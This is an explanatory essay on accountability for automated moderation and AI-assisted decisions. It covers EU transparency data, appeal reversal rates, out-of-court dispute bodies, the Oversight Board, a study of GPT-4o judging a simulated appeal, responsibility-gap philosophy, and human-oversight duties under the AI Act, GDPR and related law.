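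The free-text fields seldom make up for vague categories. Brandes drew one statement from each of 25 platforms, had a language model grade them, and checked the grades. In 18 of the 25, no free text explained why the item broke the rule. A stricter reading raised that to 24. The best statement explained that a browser extension had requested two named permissions it didn't use. Another had the French word for "empty" in the required field for facts. The sample is tiny, but it covers many kinds of platform, and a platform that wanted to explain its decision would do so in these fields.

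Some records are plainly wrong. On May 10, 2024, TikTok submitted more than 12,000 statements, about 0.1% of its total for that day, that dated the moderation before the content's publication. Other records arrive late. In the second half of 2025, the median delay between a decision and its appearance in the database was 17.6 days for TikTok and 30.9 days for X.

Papaevangelou and Votta also note that none of the eight platforms they studied reported the language of the content, since doing so is optional. Without it, researchers can't use the database to see whether moderation differs between languages, let alone how often it is wrong in each.

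The database is still useful, though it works much better for checking whether platforms report consistently than for checking whether a particular decision was right. Researchers found the contradictions in X's figures because X had to submit them, and Tessa and colleagues list X's lack of transparency among the reasons the Commission opened formal proceedings against it in December 2023. The statement sent to the user may contain more than the public version, including how to appeal.

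### The costs of keeping records

Storage is a minor cost for text. If each record took two kilobytes, 4.7 billion of them would need about 9.4 terabytes, which fits on a single large hard drive. Images and videos need far more space, and they raise the more serious problem of privacy. An archive of removed posts would include intimate pictures shared without consent and teenagers' posts about self-harm. Hackers could steal it, and governments could demand access.

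A platform can reduce this risk by keeping full records only until the appeal period ends, then keeping a random sample for audits. A few thousand cases per language would be enough to estimate most error rates. But a later investigator may need a case outside the sample, such as a video that turns out to be evidence of a war crime. Platforms could set such material aside under tighter security. The European Commission's *Data Retention Policy* (2024) also limits the public database, removing statements from search after 180 days and moving the downloadable files into storage after 540 days, although another Commission page says that downloads cover five years.

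Platforms also have reason to keep some details from the public. A spammer who knew the exact threshold and the model's instructions could adjust a message until it passed, and competitors could copy the instructions. These are good reasons not to publish the whole record, but much weaker reasons to withhold it from an auditor who has a duty of confidentiality. Users need to know the rule, the facts and how to appeal, but can usually do without the threshold.

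Confidential records are easier to alter unnoticed, but a platform can guard against this by publishing a cryptographic hash of each day's records, a short code computed from them that changes if anyone edits them. An auditor could later recompute the hash and compare it with the published one. Trujillo and colleagues suggest hashing the files of the periodic reports, and the same method would work for individual decisions. It would expose the kind of bulk editing before an audit that Brandes describes, but not a record that was false from the start.

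### Access for researchers

Under Article 40 of the DSA, researchers can apply to a national regulator for access to a very large platform's non-public data. The regulator can approve them as "vetted researchers" and require the platform to give them access. Their work must concern systemic risks in the EU, such as threats to elections or fundamental rights, or the measures platforms take against those risks. They must be independent of commercial interests and able to protect the data. A platform can object that access would endanger security or trade secrets, but it must then propose an alternative.

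This answers most of the objections to sharing records, since a researcher can see a removed post without the public seeing it. The rules for such requests took effect in October 2025, and Ranucci and colleagues wrote a year later that access under Article 40 had not been reliable. *Seeing in the dark*, an article in Internet Policy Review, points out that the law requires researchers to show that the data they request is necessary and proportionate, though they may not know what data they need until they have seen how the system works. The article argues for access to data on how whole platforms operate, not just on the activity of individual users.

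Article 40 would suit an audit of error rates better than a dispute over one post. A vetted researcher could request a random sample of removed Arabic posts with their scores, thresholds and model versions, have speakers of each dialect label the posts, and publish the results. But the platform can object that it does not have the data, so the study would depend on which records the platform had chosen to keep and for how long.

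## Appeals and independent review of automated decisions

A study of a random sample can show how often a platform is wrong, but a user who wants an account back has to appeal. The appeal may be the first time a person looks at the case. EU law limits how far a platform can automate appeals and lets users seek independent review if they lose. Most users elsewhere depend on whatever the platform offers.

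### An appeal under EU law

The statement of reasons has to tell the user how to challenge the decision. Under Article 20 of the DSA, the user then has at least six months to complain to the platform, free of charge. So does anyone who reported a post that the platform left up. If the complaint shows that the decision was wrong, the platform has to reverse it. Whatever the outcome, the platform has to give its reasons and tell the user about out-of-court bodies that can hear the dispute.

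Under Article 20(6) of the EU's Digital Services Act, as reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman, qualified staff must supervise a platform's decisions on complaints, and the platform may not make them "solely on the basis of automated means". Software alone rejected the appeal over the Al-Shifa video, and a decision made that way would not meet this standard.

It is less clear how much a person has to do. A strict reading requires someone to consider every complaint, while a looser one only requires staff to supervise the system that answers them. The strict reading seems better, because the ban on solely automated decisions would add little if supervising the system were enough. But a reviewer who spends five seconds confirming a model's draft might satisfy even the strict reading.

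A user who is still unhappy can take the dispute to a certified out-of-court body under Article 21. According to Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, both sides must engage with the body in good faith, but it can't impose a binding settlement. The user can go to court at any stage.

Appeals Centre Europe, an out-of-court body, describes one successful appeal in its *Transparency Report* (2026). In December 2025, a Czech photographer disputed Facebook's removal of an artistic nude with the nipples blurred, as Meta's rules require. Staff at the centre looked at the photo and recommended restoring it for adults only, which Meta did in March 2026.

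Camille Hanson's appeal ended with the message that she could not request another review. She runs her business from Portugal, so she should have had the same options. The message may have been accurate about Meta's own process, but a user who read only that would probably conclude that she could not take the dispute anywhere else. Appeals Centre Europe complains that platforms in general do too little to tell users about dispute bodies.

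### Appeals answered by more software

Meta deleted Athenia Rodney's accounts over alleged child exploitation material after hackers had seized them. Rodney, who had run the group JuneteenthNY for 17 years, sent identity documents, complained to the US Federal Trade Commission and messaged Meta's staff on LinkedIn. According to Constantin, nothing worked until the New York Times intervened. More than 60,000 people have signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and let a person review appeals.

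Other users describe similar experiences. The technology site Notebookcheck reports rejections that came after a few days, named no specific post and offered no way to request another review. One banned user wrote on the Oversight Board's *Public Comments Portal* that the appeal "feels like a second automated step".

These reports conflict with Meta's commitment that people will make the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts. But in its announcement from the same week, Meta promises only that people will have "a key role", which they could have even if software rejected most appeals. Constantin reports that Meta had said AI would handle appeals, which would give AI a larger role than either Meta page describes.

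Users can't see who or what decided their appeal, so their reports don't prove that no person was involved. A denial that arrives within moments almost certainly came from software, but one that takes a week, like Hanson's, could have come from software or a hurried reviewer. Meta's main defence is that older tools made the five bans the New York Times asked about, which doesn't explain how the appeals were decided. Meta could make this clear by stating in each reply whether a person had read the appeal.

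Meta has also automated its customer support. Its AI assistant can explain why a post was removed, list the user's options and track an appeal, usually answering within five seconds. The assistant could help people who don't understand the process, but it doesn't replace a review of the decision. Automated support can also be misused. Constantin reports that in May 2026 hackers used Meta's customer-service chatbot to attack 34,000 Instagram accounts.

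### How many appeals succeed

Appeals to platforms often succeed. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that users in the EU contested 165 million decisions through internal complaint systems over the DSA's first two years, and that platforms reversed 30% of them, or almost 50 million. Many of those decisions would presumably have stood if nobody had complained.

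The share of appealed decisions that platforms reverse varies widely. In a personal blog post, *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, Maynard adds up the figures that very large platforms reported for the second half of 2025. Where they disclosed the outcome, the platforms fully or partly reversed 17.7 million of 45.3 million appealed decisions, or 39%. TikTok reversed 46%, YouTube 10% and the shopping site SHEIN 94%. Google Search received 17.8 million complaints and didn't disclose the outcomes.

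Maynard calls the reversal rate the closest thing the DSA offers to a "self-graded error rate". It is a poor substitute for one, because people choose which decisions to appeal. Suppose that two platforms each remove a million posts and always decide appeals correctly:

| | Platform A | Platform B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful removals | 50,000 (5%) | 200,000 (20%) |
| Wrongful removals that users appeal | 10,000 | 10,000 |
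| Correct removals that users appeal | 9,500 | 40,000 |
| Appeals that succeed | 51% | 20% |

Platform B makes four times as many mistakes as the other platform, but its reversal rate is less than half as high. Perhaps its appeal form is so hard to find that few people with good cases use it, while determined rule-breakers always do. Platform B would look more accurate if we compared only the reversal rates.

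Reviews that miss mistakes also lower the reversal rate. If platform A reviewed appeals with a model that repeated half of the original mistakes, only 26% of appeals would succeed. YouTube's 10% reversal rate could therefore reflect good first decisions, users appealing weak cases, or reviews that miss mistakes.

Some reversals don't correct a mistake. A shop might lose a listing because a safety document is missing, then get it back by supplying the document. This may partly explain why the shopping services in Maynard's table have such high reversal rates. The totals also combine decisions by software with decisions by people, so they can't show which makes more mistakes. To measure that, a platform has to review a random sample that includes decisions nobody appealed, as Meta does for its precision figures.

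The DSA also lets platforms stop handling complaints from people who repeatedly file unfounded ones. In the second half of 2025, platforms did this about 1.65 million times, with YouTube responsible for 1.5 million. The rule is necessary because spammers can automate appeals too. But if software keeps wrongly removing someone's posts and the appeal system repeats the error, that person will seem to be filing unfounded complaints.

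Appeals are better for finding a particular fault than for estimating how many faults there are. The 98% success rate among people who appealed over the Colombian police cartoon strongly suggested that something was wrong with that entry in the bank. A sudden rise in successful appeals in one language, or after a model update, would also be a good reason to investigate.

### What Appeals Centre Europe could examine

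Very few disputes reach bodies outside the platforms. Maynard counts 14,989 sent to out-of-court bodies in the second half of 2025, about one for every 3,000 internal complaints decided. Appeals Centre Europe, which publishes detailed figures on its share of these disputes, covers six platforms, including Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube. Its staff check whether a decision followed the platform's own policies, taking into account any exceptions and human rights.

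Between April 2025 and March 2026, the Centre received more than 24,000 disputes, of which about 12,400 were eligible. It made 10,285 decisions in that time, taking 65 days on average. In 2,907 cases it reviewed the content, overturning the platform's decision in 1,714 (59%) and upholding it in 1,193. In the other 7,378 cases (72% of all decisions), the platform didn't provide the content, so the Centre made a default decision in the user's favour.

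A default decision shows that a platform failed to supply the content, not that its original decision was wrong. The share of the Centre's decided cases in which the platforms were wrong could therefore be anywhere from 17%, if they were right in all 7,378 default cases, to 88%, if they were wrong in all of them. The 59% can't narrow this range, because the platforms' failure to supply content was far from random.

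Maynard reports that 85.5% of decided out-of-court disputes in the second half of 2025 went against the platform, and suggests that stronger cases may survive to this stage or that platforms may review their own decisions too leniently. Both may be true, but the total probably includes default decisions, in which case much of it reflects missing content. For comparison, the Commission reports that out-of-court bodies overturned platforms' decisions in 52% of closed cases in the first half of 2025.

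The 59% also combines three different kinds of dispute:

| Subject of the dispute | Cases reviewed | Platform overturned |
|---|---|---|
| Content the platform left up | More than 2,100 | 63% |
| Content the platform removed | Nearly 600 | 52% |
| Account the platform suspended | Fewer than 150 | 35% |

Nearly three-quarters of the reviewed cases were about content that stayed up, so the 59% reflects missed violations more than wrongful removals. More than 1,000 of the cases came from three organisations that collect examples of hate speech. One of them, the Slovak group digiQ, won 84% of its disputes. It knows the rules and the language, and presumably submits the clearest violations it finds. Its success shows that platforms leave up a good deal of hate speech in Slovak that breaks their own rules, but it doesn't show what share they miss.

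The Centre's figures don't separate automated decisions from human ones either. A reviewer may have approved a post that a classifier had correctly flagged, as happened in the emoji cases.

The most serious gap in independent review concerns account suspensions. Users sent Appeals Centre Europe more than 5,000 eligible disputes about them, and platforms supplied the content in fewer than 150. Some platforms said they couldn't locate it, even when the user had provided all the agreed details. Others sent the text of the user's profile, which the Centre says is "of little use". Without the post that led to a suspension, a platform can't show that the suspension was justified.

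The 35% may not be typical, because platforms supplied so few cases. They may have found it easier to produce the post when the violation was obvious. If so, the true share of wrongful suspensions among these disputes would be higher. The Centre also asks only for the last post that supposedly broke the rules. If a ban followed five strikes, the Centre could not tell whether any of the first four were wrong.

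Winning a dispute may not change anything, because the decisions aren't binding on platforms. The Centre sent platforms more than 1,000 decisions on the three organisations' disputes and knows of only a handful that the platforms carried out. In March 2026, another group reported hundreds of racist Instagram posts about a Champions League match, many of which compared Black players to monkeys. By the time the Centre published its report, it had reviewed 20 of the posts and found that all of them broke Meta's rules, but several were still online.

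Some platforms comply with the Centre's decisions. TikTok told the Centre it had carried out a decision in favour of a Romanian user whose account it had suspended over a post that wasn't hate speech. Overall, though, the Centre gives users an independent opinion more reliably than a remedy. In Bovens's terms, it can question the platform and pass judgement, but the platform faces few consequences for ignoring it. The Centre, other dispute bodies, platforms and regulators are discussing better standards during 2026.

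### The Oversight Board and account bans

The Oversight Board's decisions on individual posts bind Meta, but its charter doesn't let it hear users' appeals against account bans. Its first case about a ban, decided in June 2026, came by referral from Meta. The account, which had more than 70,000 Instagram followers, had posted a female journalist's face with a bullseye over it. The Board upheld the ban in *Account Ban for Targeting Public Figures* (2026).

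People made both the mistakes and the final decision in this case. The journalist complained through Meta employees she knew. The first review removed a post that insulted her but left up the two that threatened her. Only a second review found the threats and led to the ban. The Board pointed out that someone without her contacts would have had no recourse. Rodney had the same problem as a user who had lost her accounts, and she got them back only after a newspaper took an interest.

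The Board received more than 750 public comments that met its terms, and most were about a different problem from the one Meta had referred. Many came from people who said Meta had banned them for child exploitation content when they had never posted any. Others said that hackers had used their accounts, that they couldn't appeal, or that no person seemed to have been involved even in the appeal. The comments are not a random sample and the Board didn't verify them, but they show what kind of case the Board should hear next.

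In response, the Board set out five principles. Platforms should publish clear rules on permanent bans, give users detailed reasons, share information with one another about accounts that make credible threats of violence, provide fair and effective appeals, and report how many accounts they ban and why. Meta's rules fell short of the first principle because one of its pages listed five strikes as the point at which a 30-day restriction could follow, and another listed ten.

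The reasons given to users should include the role that automation played, and users should be able to reply in writing so that an appeal can include information the original decision lacked. If Rodney had been able to explain that hackers controlled her account, a competent reviewer or even a competent model would have had a reason to check the login records.

The Oversight Board says appeals against bans are not effective "if they run the same decision through the same automated process". It accepts that AI can improve reviews but wants platforms to prioritise human review in "edge cases", especially where a single violation leads to a ban.

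Deciding what counts as an edge case is difficult. A test based only on the model's uncertainty would have missed the Al-Shifa video. A better test would also depend on what the user stands to lose and whether the appeal raises a fact the model did not have.

The Board offered the five principles as guidance. It made no formal recommendations to Meta because the case was a pilot, though it expects to make them in later account cases. The case was also an easy one for Meta, which chose it and had reached the right result. A case in which software had banned an innocent person would be a much harder test of the appeal system.

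### Oversight of language models

The Board has also begun to examine the language models that Meta is introducing. When Meta announced its plans in March 2026, the Board's co-chairs (Aswad and colleagues) welcomed the possible benefits, including fewer wrongful removals and better explanations. They also worried that language models might decide what people can say without human rights "necessarily at their core". They asked Meta to regularly audit how the models actually perform and to publish the results of its tests across cultures and conflict zones.

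On October 1, the Oversight Board opened a public consultation for a report on how all companies should use language models in moderation. The consultation covers auditing, how platforms should choose cases for human review, and how appeals should work. The report doesn't appear to have come out yet.

The Board has had early, confidential access to Meta's new system, which few outsiders have had. This should let it ask better questions than a researcher who has only the published figures. Its report would be much more useful if it included error rates by language and policy, but confidentiality may prevent this. Without those rates, readers will have to trust the Board's judgement of a company that funds it.

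### Should people decide every appeal?

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) recommends that users be able to appeal moderation decisions and add context, and that appeals be "promptly evaluated and decided by human moderators". Its eight recommendations from July 2026 also include telling users when automation is involved, auditing systems for bias, and using automation to help moderators rather than replace them. The EFF also asks lawmakers not to pass laws that effectively require automated moderation. For example, a platform that must remove posts within an hour has little choice but to use software.

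The recommendations draw on the Santa Clara Principles, content moderation standards that civil society groups relaunched in 2021. Under the principles, companies should automate removals and suspensions only when they have "sufficiently high confidence" in the quality and accuracy of the process, and they should give users clear and accessible ways to get support.

Volume, the usual objection to human review, is a weaker objection for appeals than for first decisions. The 165 million complaints in the EU amount to about 226,000 a day. At five minutes each, human review would take about 2,400 eight-hour shifts a day across all the platforms. This is expensive, but the companies are very large. The number of complaints would grow if people came to trust the process, and some languages have few qualified reviewers. Reviewers would also have to look at more horrific material.

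Speed is a better argument for using models. A small business can lose most of its customers while it waits 65 days for a decision, and a model can read an appeal in seconds. If a simple classifier made the first decision, a current language model may also give the case a real second look, provided that the two don't make the same mistakes.

Letting a model grant appeals but not refuse them would provide much of this benefit. Suppose 1,000 users appeal against removals and 400 are right. If the model grants 320 of the justified appeals and 30 of the unjustified ones, 320 users get their posts back at once, and people have to read only the remaining 650 appeals. Thirty violating posts would return, but nobody would lose an appeal without a person considering it.

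This arrangement wouldn't suit fraud or other dangerous material, because scammers would keep rewriting appeals until the model accepted one. It also wouldn't work when a complaint asks the platform to take down someone else's post, because granting it would restrict another person. And since only 80 of the 650 remaining appeals would be justified, reviewers might get used to refusing them. Mixing in some appeals that the model would have granted, without marking which they were, would help keep the reviewers alert and measure how often they wrongly refused. In the EU, qualified staff would still have to supervise the model's decisions, including those in the user's favour.

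### A model in the role of appeal judge

Some people might ask why a person should decide at all if a model applies the rules better. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) repeated an experiment in which 31 US federal judges had each decided a simulated war crimes appeal. The defendant, a military officer, had been convicted of helping an army that committed atrocities. The legal question was whether the prosecution had to prove that the officer directed this help specifically at the crimes.

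The experiment varied two things. Half of the judges received a precedent that supported the conviction, and half received one that supported reversing it. The defendant was either a remorseful man who had worked for reconciliation or an unrepentant one who ridiculed the court, which should have made no difference to the legal question. Posner and Saran gave the same case to GPT-4o 100 times, 25 for each combination. An earlier study had also given it to 91 law students. The reported differences between the groups imply these results:

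| Share upholding the conviction | Precedent supports conviction | Precedent supports reversal |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98% | 76% |
| Federal judges | 65% | 86% |
| Law students | 92% | 60% |

GPT-4o followed the precedent more closely than the judges did, and the defendant's character had no significant effect on its decisions. The judges were more lenient towards the sympathetic defendant, though none of them mentioned sympathy in their reasons. So a person's written reasons, like a model's, may leave out what influenced the decision. In three cases, a judge's reasons supported the opposite result from the one the judge had chosen, while GPT-4o made no such mistake. However, the judges had only an hour, and there were only about eight of them for each combination of conditions.

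The right-hand column shows that GPT-4o upheld the conviction about three-quarters of the time even when the precedent supported reversal. The precedent was persuasive, not binding, so these decisions weren't necessarily wrong, but the students followed it more often than GPT-4o did. Posner and Saran suspect that the model leans towards upholding the lower court. In a platform's appeal system, the same tendency would leave wrongful removals in place.

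The wording of the task affected this tendency. When Posner and Saran asked GPT-4o to assess the trial court's decision as a legal scholar, it disagreed with the court much more often where the precedent supported reversal. But it also became more likely to agree with the conviction of the sympathetic defendant, which makes no legal sense. A platform that used a model for appeals would need to test its instructions to the model on both wrongful and correct removals.

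GPT-4o is an old model, so Posner and Saran reran the experiment with several others, including Gemini 3 Pro. In 12 of 14 reruns, the models again decided more like the students than like the judges. They conclude from this that the models are worse judges, since few people would want students to replace professionals. This argument isn't decisive, because experience may have taught the judges bad habits as well as wisdom. Posner and Saran's stronger argument is that judges sometimes depart from a rule because following it would produce an absurd or unjust result.

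A rule-following model may be better suited to moderation than to war crimes appeals. Most platform appeals depend on a written policy, and users have good reason to want the same policy applied to everyone. But moderators also need to recognise exceptions, and details about the person can matter, as they do with war footage. The experiment rewarded ignoring the defendant's character, so it can't show whether a model can identify when such details are relevant.

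The experiment also doesn't show that people would have reason to accept a model's decision. A court's authority rests partly on how accurately its judges apply precedent, but also on the fact that the law appoints them, they have to hear both sides and publish their reasons, and a higher court can correct them. Posner and Saran didn't measure any of these other sources of authority, and no real defendant's freedom depended on the result. They suggest that AI might settle low-stakes disputes with clear rules, but that human judges should be able to review the outcome and keep ultimate control.

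A platform moderator doesn't have a judge's authority. A contractor who upholds a ban after thirty seconds, on the instructions of the company that imposed it, gives the user little more than a model would. The user needs a reviewer who will consider their side, wasn't involved in the original decision, and can make the platform reverse it. Appeals Centre Europe's reviewers meet the first two conditions when the platform sends them the content, but they can't compel the platform to act on their findings.

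## Who is responsible in law and who signs off

Appeals Centre Europe can find that a platform's decision was wrong, but it doesn't establish who at the platform was responsible. Some philosophers argue that there may be no one who is responsible when the decision came from software that learns.

### The responsibility gap

Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), starts from the principle that it is fair to hold people responsible for an outcome only if they had enough control over it, which requires that they knew the relevant facts and were free to choose differently. With an ordinary machine, somebody usually has that control. The manufacturer specifies what the machine does, so an operator who follows the manual can predict its behaviour. If someone burns down their house with a normal candle, they are responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is.

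Machines that learn don't fit this arrangement. In one of Matthias's examples, the lifts in an office tower adapt to traffic, and one day they leave an executive waiting for half an hour, so the executive misses a meeting and the company loses a lot of money. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the system had changed its own settings since it was installed. Matthias concludes that nobody had enough control to be blamed fairly, and calls this a responsibility gap.

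Having a person check the machine does not easily close the responsibility gap. Another of Matthias's examples is a program that diagnoses lung cancer in places without a senior pathologist. An expert could verify each diagnosis and take responsibility for it, but a place with enough experts to do that would not need the program. A platform that automates moderation because it has too few reviewers has the same problem.

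The argument fits today's classifiers and judge models less well than it fits the lifts. The lifts kept learning while in use. A moderation model usually stays fixed between updates, so its developer can test the version that will run. Matthias also dismisses statistical knowledge of a machine's errors because it can't guarantee that a particular decision will be right. Nobody can predict which post a classifier will wrongly remove, but a manager who keeps a threshold knowing that one removal in ten is a mistake has chosen to accept that rate and can fairly be asked to defend it.

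### Who could still be responsible

The philosopher Deborah Johnson argues that responsibility gaps come from human decisions, not from the technology itself. As *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (2022) summarises her argument, a gap appears only if people fail to build systems they can understand and control. The paper also warns that holding an algorithm responsible may merely shield its makers from liability. On this view, a company that hands most of its reviewing to software can't plead lack of control, because it chose to give up control. This seems right for the executives who made the choice, but it applies less clearly to the reviewer at the end of the process, who had no part in it.

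Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility* (2024), argues that the real difficulty is having too many responsible people. Kiener borrows Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through bad luck. Nobody should blame the driver, but it would be callous for the driver to walk away as if the death had nothing to do with them, and they owe the parents an answer. Kiener's rule is that people must answer for a harm if they helped to cause it during an activity that obliged them to guard against it, even if they were not at fault. A small contribution may weaken this duty but does not remove it.

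Under this rule, the people who trained the classifier, lowered its threshold and let software reject the appeal in the Al-Shifa video case would all owe the user an answer. Kiener allows a short answer, such as an assurance that the person took proper care and failed anyway. That may be all a blameless driver can offer, but a user whose post has disappeared also needs someone who can find out what went wrong and correct it, and Kiener's rule doesn't ensure that such a person exists.

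Another possibility is to assign responsibility in advance. Champagne and Tonkens (2013), in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare*, propose that a person of high standing could sign a "blank check" for autonomous weapons, publicly accepting responsibility for whatever the weapons do. In return, the person would get the prestige of the office. They admit that blaming someone with no causal link to an act is normally scapegoating, but argue that informed consent makes it fair. Nyholm and Lang propose something similar for medicine, where people would voluntarily take on some responsibility for opaque AI systems' errors, though these are not strictly their fault.

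This works only if the consent is real. A senior executive can refuse the post, or insist on having the power to stop the system before taking the job. A reviewer on an hourly wage who has to click "approve" to keep the job has accepted the blame without being able to do either.

### What a chain of models changes

A bank might use one model to recommend whether to grant each loan and a second model to approve the recommendation. If an employee then sees both results and clicks to confirm 800 times a day, an eight-hour shift without breaks leaves 36 seconds per case.

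The bank's staff can each rely on someone else's check. The team behind the first model tolerates some errors because the second model should catch them. The team behind the second model sets it leniently because a person makes the final decision. The employee signs off because two models have already agreed. If the models tend to make the same mistakes and nobody has measured how often, nobody knows how many people the bank is wrongly refusing.

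This makes blame harder to place than it would be with one model, but somebody chose to connect the models and could easily have tested them together on a few hundred human-labelled cases, so not knowing is a poor excuse. For the most part, then, the chain hides the choices people are responsible for but doesn't eliminate them. Llorca Albareda (2025), in *Uncovering the gap*, similarly argues that the AI responsibility gap reduces to the old problem of many hands.

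Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, distinguish blame from people's ability to explain their decisions, among other things, and a long chain can reduce that ability. Romanchuk and Bondar (2026), in *The Responsibility Vacuum*, describe how this happens when companies use AI agents to write software. They argue that to be responsible for a decision, a person needs both the authority to make it and the capacity to understand it, which takes time, attention and access to the underlying material. If decisions arrive much faster than anyone can examine them, the person who signs has the authority but not the capacity to understand them.

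The bank's employee is in this position. If a careful review takes five minutes, one person can do 96 in an eight-hour day, so the bank needs nine people to review 800 cases a day. If it has only one, that employee's name goes on every decision, including those the employee can't have understood.

Romanchuk and Bondar also argue that adding automated checks makes the problem worse. A busy reviewer looks at the results of the checks because that is quicker than looking at the work, and the company's records show the same approval either way. They support this with reasoning and simplified examples, without measurements, and they assume that real review collapses beyond some workload. An extra check can prevent bad decisions even if it leaves the person who signs with less understanding. An applicant might well prefer a more accurate process to one that an employee understands better, but the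 bank can't then use the employee's signature as evidence that a person considered the application.

They say that an organisation in this position must slow down to the speed of its reviewers, make someone responsible for whole batches or the whole system, or let the system decide and accept liability for the results. Current law doesn't force the bank to make that choice openly, although several rules make it harder to avoid.

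### Oversight and logging under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act divides duties between providers, which develop an AI system and put it on the market, and deployers, which use it. The strictest duties apply to uses the Act classes as high-risk. The National Law Review lists employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure among them. The Act's list does not include ordinary content moderation or the grading of other models, so these duties don't cover most of the decisions described so far, though they would cover the bank's.

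Under Article 14, providers must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively. The people overseeing it must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output, overrule it and stop it. Article 12 requires the system to log events automatically, so that people can trace how it operated and spot risks.

Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also monitor the system, keep the logs they control for at least six months, and tell people when a listed high-risk system makes or assists decisions about them.

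None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were originally due to apply from August 2, 2026, the date older guides to the Act still give. In July the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to December 2, 2027 for listed uses such as credit assessment, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices. The regulation attributes the delay to the late arrival of technical standards and national supervisory arrangements.

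It also leaves a loophole for older systems. If a system is already in use when the duties start, they apply only once its design changes significantly. The exception is systems intended for public authorities, which must comply by August 2, 2030 regardless. A private bank that installed its models in autumn 2027 and did not change their design could therefore avoid the duties for years. Much will depend on whether replacing a model with a newer version counts as a significant change.

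Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have separate duties under the Act, and these duties already apply. Article 55 requires them to evaluate their models for systemic risks, including with adversarial tests. It doesn't explicitly require a person to check a judge model's scores.

### When a score counts as a decision

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to the bank now. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company can still make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, if a law authorises them, or if the person explicitly consents. If it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

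Under 2018 guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities, a company cannot avoid Article 22 by having an employee simply approve an automated decision. The employee must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied similar reasoning to Uber, which had deactivated several drivers' accounts over alleged fraud. Uber said that its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found that it had not shown their involvement to be much more than symbolic.

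In its *SCHUFA* judgment of December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union considered a different way of dividing a decision, in which one company calculates a score and another acts on it. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates the probability that a person will repay a debt. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving her score, and she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA gave only a general explanation, citing trade secrecy, and argued that the bank had made the decision.

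The court ruled that calculating the score was an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on the score. According to the German court's account of the facts, a low score led to a refusal in almost every case. If only the bank's final step counted as the decision, the applicant could be left without an explanation from either company, because the agency hadn't made the decision and the bank didn't know how the agency had calculated the score. So if our bank bought its first model's recommendations from another company, and the bank's staff nearly always followed them, that company could be making the decisions in law.

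How often a person agrees with the models doesn't by itself show how much they rely on them. An employee who confirms 796 of 800 recommendations might be careless, or might have two excellent models. Having other people review a sample without seeing the models' results would help show which. If they found that about 40 in every 800 recommendations were wrong, the employee's four reversals would have caught at most a tenth of the errors, which would be strong evidence that the review was a formality.

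In February 2025, in a case about an Austrian credit check, the same court ruled that people can demand an understandable explanation of the procedure and principles that a company actually applied to their data. A complicated formula is not enough. An explanation that a model writes after the decision might not be enough either, since it may be inaccurate.

### Audits of large platforms

Under Article 37 of the DSA, platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The auditor checks whether the company met its duties under the Act, including the duty to have qualified staff supervise decisions on complaints. If the auditor's opinion is negative or includes recommendations, the company has a month to report how it will respond, and it must justify not following any recommendation it ignores.

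The audit firm must have relevant expertise, can't charge a fee that depends on the result, and can't have sold the platform other services on the same matters in the previous year. But the platform chooses and pays the firm. The audit covers the platform's duties as a whole, so a favourable opinion doesn't mean the auditor relabelled a sample of removed posts.

### The 800 cases under each rule

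South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, imposes similar duties for "high-impact" AI, a category that includes loan screening. Businesses must have people supervise the system, must explain its results and main criteria as far as technically possible, and must document how they do both. The largest administrative fine is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), a small amount for a large bank.

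The table below assumes that every duty already applies. For the DSA, it assumes that the same workflow decides complaints about bans on a very large platform.

| Duty | On paper | In substance |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 (provider) | Met by an override button and a warning about automation bias | Possibly met, since the bank, not the provider, sets the caseload |
| AI Act, Article 12 (provider) | Met by a log of scores, approvals and clicks | Largely met, though a click doesn't show what the employee considered |
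| AI Act, Article 26 (deployer) | Met by a trained employee with authority to overrule the models | Not met, because 36 seconds is too little support for a real review |
| GDPR, Article 22 (whoever makes the decision) | Apparently outside the rule, because a person confirms each case | Probably an automated decision, which needs a legal exception and safeguards |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act (business) | Met by a named human supervisor and a file of documents | Doubtful, for the same reason as Article 26 |
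| DSA, Article 37 (platform) | Met by commissioning the yearly audit | Depends on whether the auditor retests decisions |

The AI Act sets no maximum caseload, so the bank could dispute the verdict on Article 26. It could argue that most applications are simple, that the employee spends ten seconds on those and several minutes on the rest, and that overall results are good. This would be reasonable if the bank could show that the employee recognised the difficult cases. The log kept to comply with Article 12 would help to settle this, because if the time between clicks hardly varied, that would be evidence of a breach of Article 26.

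EU lawmakers set a stricter rule for reviewers when AI identifies people remotely from their face or another biometric feature. Article 14 generally requires at least two people to verify the match separately before anyone acts on it. Under that rule, the bank would need 17 reviewers at five minutes a case, which may explain why lawmakers didn't extend it to every loan.

### A named official

Some proposals would make a particular person responsible. Britain already does this in finance. Under its Senior Managers Regime, each senior manager at a bank is responsible for a defined part of the business, and regulators can penalise the manager personally if the firm breaks a rule in that area and the manager failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee asked the Financial Conduct Authority to publish guidance on how the regime applies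 to harm from AI, including how much assurance senior managers should have about the systems they oversee.

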